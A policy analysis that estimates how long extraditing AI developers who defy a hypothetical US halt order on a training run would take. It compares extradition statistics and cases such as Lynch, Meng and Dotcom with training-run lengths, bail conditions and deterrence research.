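The European Union publishes the best statistics on how long extradition takes. In 2023, courts took an average of 20 days from arrest to decide on a European Arrest Warrant when the suspect consented and 60 days when they did not, according to the European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025). The handover should normally follow within ten days of the final decision.

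Contested cases took an average of 20 days in Romania, 27 in Poland and 160 in Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters. Ireland's average had been 309 days in 2022. Ireland blamed most of the delays on suspects who absconded, questions referred to the European Court of Justice, and appeals in similar cases. A halt-order offense would be new to every court in Europe, so it could easily lead to a referral to the Court of Justice.

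Contested cases have also become slower. They took an average of 45 days in 2018, according to the European e-Justice Portal, and 72 days in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, according to Agence Europe's *Member States' judicial authorities issued 14,789 European arrest warrants in 2021*. The average fell to 54 days in 2021 but has risen since. In 2024 a larger share of arrests ended in surrender, but some countries still missed their deadlines, according to the European Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information* (2026).

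These averages come from only 21 of the 27 member states, and they leave out the time police spend looking for the suspect. They also mostly reflect familiar crimes such as theft, criminal damage and drug offenses, which were the most common reasons for a warrant in 2023. Courts reported only 54 refusals for lack of dual criminality and 16 because the offense took place outside the country that wanted the suspect. Both objections would be far more common in halt-order cases, and arguing about them takes time.

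Britain's figures are older and less reliable. The Home Office (2014) told a parliamentary committee that surrender to another EU country took about three months under the European Arrest Warrant, while extradition under the older European Convention on Extradition took about ten months and sometimes much longer. Extradition under the Convention also cost more, £62,000 against £13,000. The minister Brokenshire (2016), in *Extradition*, repeated the ten-month figure for countries outside the EU, but another minister, Lewis (2019), in *Extradition*, told Parliament that the department held no statistics on how long cases took.

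Any British average would also rest on few cases, so one or two very long ones could change a year's average. Britain extradited between 17 and 23 people a year to stand trial in countries outside the European system from 2019 to 2022, according to Home Office figures, which exclude Scotland.

Extradition involving the United States takes more than a year on average from request to surrender, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Extradition?* Canada's average was longer, at about two and a half years, according to the Government of Canada (2013), which also said that Canada took 13 years to extradite Rakesh Saxena to Thailand on fraud charges. In committee testimony published by openparliament.ca (2023), a witness estimated 18 months to two years for a suspect who goes through every stage, and up to ten years in a very litigious case.

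The average time to surrender counts only people who were surrendered. It leaves out suspects who defeated the request or are still fighting it, so it makes extradition look quicker and more dependable than it is.

### Six well-funded defendants

The chief executive could afford to fight extradition for years, so the cases of other wealthy or well-supported defendants may be a better guide than the averages. The United States requested the extradition of all six people in the table. The only one not already mentioned is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a New York jury later convicted of fraud.

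| Defendant | Country of arrest | Date of arrest | Outcome | Time since arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Bahamas | December 12, 2022 | Surrendered December 21, 2022 | 9 days |
| Do Kwon | Montenegro | March 23, 2023 | Surrendered December 31, 2024 | 21 months |
| Meng Wanzhou | Canada | December 1, 2018 | Freed under an agreement September 24, 2021 | 34 months |
| Mike Lynch | Britain | February 5, 2020 | Surrendered May 11, 2023 | 39 months |
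| Julian Assange | Britain | April 11, 2019 | Freed under a plea deal June 24, 2024 | 62 months |
| Kim Dotcom | New Zealand | January 20, 2012 | Lost an appeal July 1, 2026, and sought another | More than 14 years |

Bankman-Fried was extradited quickly because he consented. He had first said he would fight extradition, but a judge denied him bail, and he changed his mind after about a week in a Bahamian prison. The speed had a drawback for prosecutors, who later dropped a campaign-finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to surrender him for it.

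Kwon served four months in Montenegro for using a forged passport. The United States and South Korea sought his extradition, and Montenegrin courts repeatedly overturned each other's rulings on where he should go and who should decide. The justice minister finally chose the United States.

Lynch waited about 18 months for the district judge's decision and six more for the Home Secretary's. The Home Secretary had asked for extra time to see the judgment in a civil lawsuit over the same company sale. Lynch's appeal to the High Court took another 15 months.

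Meng's judge dealt with dual criminality first, which took until May 2020. Her lawyers then argued about President Trump's remarks and how Canadian officials had questioned her at the airport, and in 2021 they won a further pause to study bank documents from Hong Kong. She reached her agreement with prosecutors about a month after the hearings ended.

The United States caused part of the delay in Assange's case because it lost the first decision, appealed, and then had to offer several rounds of assurances. The pandemic also postponed his main hearing by several months. Chambers and Partners, a legal directory, traces the affair to August 2010, when Sweden issued a warrant on unrelated allegations.

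In Dotcom's case, New Zealand's courts took until November 2020 to settle whether he was eligible for surrender. The justice minister did not order his surrender until August 2024. Dotcom challenged the order, and two courts had rejected his challenge by July 2026.

These six are not a random sample, since most of them are famous partly because they fought extradition. Few people have heard of Andrus Nomm, a Megaupload programmer who was arrested by Dutch police in the same month as Dotcom and agreed to go to the United States. Official averages don't represent AI developers either, because they are based largely on the cases of thieves and drug dealers.

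The chief executive's case would probably be like Lynch's. The engineer's might be more ordinary, unless the company paid for the engineer's lawyers. The company would have good reason to pay, since the engineer might testify if extradited.

People without much money can also hold up extradition for years. New Zealand police arrested a man in October 2022 over an alleged assault in Australia in 2014, according to Bankside Chambers. A judge approved his surrender six months later, the High Court overturned that decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it in 2025. According to TheLawyerMag's *Supreme Court finds man ineligible for surrender under Extradition Act*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that New Zealand could not surrender him because of the delay. British judges don't usually let suspects benefit from a delay they caused by running away, but a chief executive who had moved to London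 before the halt order and lived there openly could blame the delay on American prosecutors.

### Adding up the stages

The times below are estimates for an American request to Britain, starting with the arrest.

| Stage | Suspect consents | Ordinary contest without an appeal | Full contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision | Up to 1 month | 8 months | 8 to 18 months |
| Home Secretary's decision | Up to 1 month | 2 months | 2 to 6 months |
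| High Court appeal | None | None | 15 to 27 months |
| Supreme Court or European Court of Human Rights | None | None | 3 to 12 months |
| Handover | Up to 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | Up to 3 months | 11 months | 29 to 64 months |

The figures for an ordinary contested case are based on the early stages of a Canadian request described in a High Court judgment. British police arrested the suspect on March 29, 2023, the judge sent the case to the Home Secretary on November 27, and a minister ordered extradition on January 15, 2024. Adding a month for the handover brings the total to 11 months, close to the Home Office's old average of ten. But the suspect appealed, and the case was still before the High Court in 2025.

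The longer times for the judge and the Home Secretary, and the shorter time for the High Court, come from Lynch's case. The longer time for the High Court comes from a judgment on an American request, published by BAILII, a free legal database. The Home Secretary ordered extradition in that case in October 2022, and the appeal lasted into 2025, though the court called the appeal's history "unusually protracted". The Supreme Court took about three months to refuse to hear Assange's appeal in 2022. The 12-month figure for that stage is an assumption, and a case that the European Court of Human Rights agreed to hear could take longer.

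A provisional arrest lets police detain a suspect sooner, but it may not speed up the handover much. Britain allows at least 45 days after the arrest for the full extradition papers to arrive, according to *United Kingdom*, the Council of Europe's guide to British extradition procedure.

These totals also leave out the time before the arrest. American prosecutors charged Lynch in November 2018, 14 months before British police arrested him. A government that had watched a forbidden training run from the start might move faster, but it would still have to gather evidence against each suspect, draft the charges and prepare the request.

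Even the shortest fully contested extradition would take more than half of a president's four-year term. The next president might cancel the halt order or lose interest in the prosecution. An AI company's chief executive who expected this would have another reason to appeal at every stage.

### How many training runs fit into the wait

If extraditing a developer takes T months and a training run lasts L months, about T/L consecutive runs can take place in the meantime. For example, a 36-month extradition leaves time for 12 three-month runs.

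Three months is a reasonable estimate for the length of a recent large training run. A researcher at Epoch AI, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that such runs often take up to 90 days and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. But Llama 3 came out in 2024, and the researcher also estimated that runs have been getting about 30% longer every year. If that continued, a comparable run would last almost six months by the end of 2026.

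Training runs cannot usefully keep getting longer forever, because chips and training methods improve and at some point a company does better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of more than a year unlikely under present conditions. It estimates that run length is growing by about 40% a year, which would bring the largest runs to a full year around 2029, with a plausible range of 2026 to 2036.

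The next table shows how many complete runs would fit into each extradition scenario.

| Time until return | 3-month runs | 6-month runs | 12-month runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, up to 3 months | 1 at most | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary contest, 11 months | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Full contest, 29 to 64 months | 9 to 21 | 4 to 10 | 2 to 5 |

The higher numbers probably exaggerate what a real company would do, because companies do not train one large model after another without a break. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that developers first run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. A company that had fled abroad would have to do this work too, possibly with fewer chips than before. It might manage two or three important models during a three-year contest, not 12.

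Even one completed training run might be too many, because the halt order exists to address the government's fear of what a single model could do. Police would probably arrest the suspects partway through a run. If they did so 30 days into a 90-day run, 60 days would remain. An average contested case under the European Arrest Warrant, the fastest large extradition system, takes 60 days to decide and up to ten more for the handover, so the run would end before the suspects were handed over.

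The government might also find out about the training run too late. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. If officials learned about the run from the announcement, the model would already be finished before they started an extradition case.

Models could also improve a lot while an extradition case is pending. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimated in November 2026, an 11-month case would allow as much progress as 22 months did before. The estimate is for one leading company with plenty of chips, and a smaller group in exile would probably advance more slowly.

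The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete gives a similar result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task an agent can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Globaia used METR's data to estimate a length of roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and found that it was doubling every 129 days. At that pace, it would grow about sixfold during an ordinary contest and more than a hundredfold during the shortest full contest. The second figure is only a rough guide, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and a halt that worked would slow the trend.

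### What an early arrest could do

An arrest can come much sooner than a surrender. A Canadian judge issued a warrant for Meng on November 30, 2018, and police detained her the next day. If the training run depended on the research director's judgment, the project could lose its most important person in the first week of the case.

Losing a developer would matter most early in a run, or when something goes wrong. Large runs can become unstable, and somebody then has to decide whether to go back to an earlier saved version, change the settings or start again. In the last weeks of a smooth run, colleagues might only have to keep the chips working.

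Bail could soon undo the effect of an arrest. Meng got bail after ten days and lived in her Vancouver house with an electronic ankle monitor. Dotcom spent about a month in custody, and a year after his arrest he launched a new file-storage company, Mega, while still fighting extradition over the old one. His co-defendants Mathias Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk helped build it. The research director could likewise keep working while on bail, with a laptop and an internet connection.

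American prosecutors would therefore ask the British court to ban the suspects from AI work as a condition of bail. Such a ban might be hard to get, because British courts set bail conditions mainly to ensure that suspects return to court, commit no crimes and leave witnesses alone. If training the model is legal in Britain, the director's lawyers could argue that there is no crime to prevent. A judge might still restrict contact with the other suspects, or bar the director from the data center if it held records that were evidence of fraud.

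Close supervision does not always prevent an escape. Carlos Ghosn was on bail in Tokyo, with a camera outside his front door, when he fled to Lebanon. With his case in mind, a court might keep the chief executive in custody. This would keep them away from the project for as long as the case lasted, even if Britain ultimately refused surrender. Assange spent more than five years in a London prison without an American trial. Deliberately using extradition proceedings as a punishment would be an abuse, but a long detention would have much the same effect on a company.

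Even if a developer were arrested, colleagues could keep working. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024 and released him on bail four days later. He could not leave France for months, but he remained Telegram's chief executive and the service kept running. Although this was a French prosecution rather than an extradition, it suggests that a company may change little after its leader is arrested.

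Megaupload, by contrast, closed immediately. American authorities seized its web addresses on the day New Zealand police arrested Dotcom, and the site depended on servers in the United States. The equivalent for a training run in Britain would be shutting down the data center. The British government would need separate legal power to do that, because an American extradition request covers only the suspects. If Britain had that power and was willing to use it, the run could stop within hours and the length of the extradition case would matter much less.

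Arresting several people at once might do more than arresting the chief executive alone. If police detained the research director, the engineer and the few others who knew how to restart the system after a failure, the run might stop at the next serious fault. But prosecutors would need evidence against each of them, and a large company might have replacements ready.

### Deterrence before anyone leaves

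Even though extradition takes longer than a training run, the threat of it could still deter developers from defying the order if they believed they would eventually face trial.

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that the chance of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do, particularly when sentences are already long. Severity can still matter. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) found that a California law imposing at least 25 years in prison for a third serious conviction reduced arrests by 17% to 20% among people who already had two such convictions.

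Studies of burglars and drug users may not apply to AI executives, who can pay lawyers to assess the risk and might make billions from a successful model. There is less research on corporate crime. A 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that any single measure, such as a new law or penalty, deterred companies. Combining several measures, such as inspections and penalties, worked better. Extradition might also work best alongside chip inspections and fines.

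A long prison sentence may deter less than a short one if surrender is unlikely. To use invented percentages, a 20-year sentence with a 5% chance of surrender and conviction amounts to an expected year in prison, while a two-year sentence with a 60% chance amounts to about 14 months. The Sanders-Casar bill would set a 20-year maximum but do little to make surrender likely. Persuading Britain, Canada and the Emirates to pass matching offenses with two-year sentences might deter more developers than raising the American maximum to life.

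Past requests are only a rough guide to the chances of extraditing a developer. From April 2007 to July 2014, the United States made 106 extradition requests to Britain, which extradited 72 people and refused 14 requests, according to the Home Office. Refusals may have been few partly because the requests were mostly for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and because prosecutors tend not to spend money on requests they expect to lose. Unlike most suspects, developers could also choose their country of refuge before breaking the order.

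The prospect of a severe sentence can also slow extradition. According to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand, an American lawyer advised New Zealand's justice minister that Dotcom could expect between 30 and 150 years in prison if convicted. Dotcom was 50 when the minister ordered his surrender, so he had a strong reason to keep fighting. A chief executive facing 20 years would probably use every appeal, but might agree to be extradited if offered 18 months.

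Delay may weaken deterrence too, but the evidence is mixed. Hawaii tried giving people short jail terms almost immediately after they broke the conditions of their probation. In a randomized trial published in 2009, people in the program were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. A larger trial in four other states, published in 2016, found no general benefit. These programs punished people within days, so they provide little evidence of whether a developer would care if a trial came in one year or five.

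The threat would probably work better on engineers than on the chief executive, who has more to gain from the run. A large training run needs many engineers, and if enough stayed behind, the company might have to postpone the run. But those who did move would be the least afraid of prosecution or the most committed to the project, so later threats would have less effect on them.

Sealed charges cannot deter anyone, so a government that wanted to stop developers from leaving would have to announce the penalties and its agreements with other countries by the time it issued the halt order.

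The first case would be especially important because developers would have no earlier ones to judge by. If Britain surrendered the chief executive within a year, other companies might decide that moving was not worth the risk. If a British judge refused because defying a halt order was not a crime there, any company thinking of leaving could use the public judgment to choose where to go.
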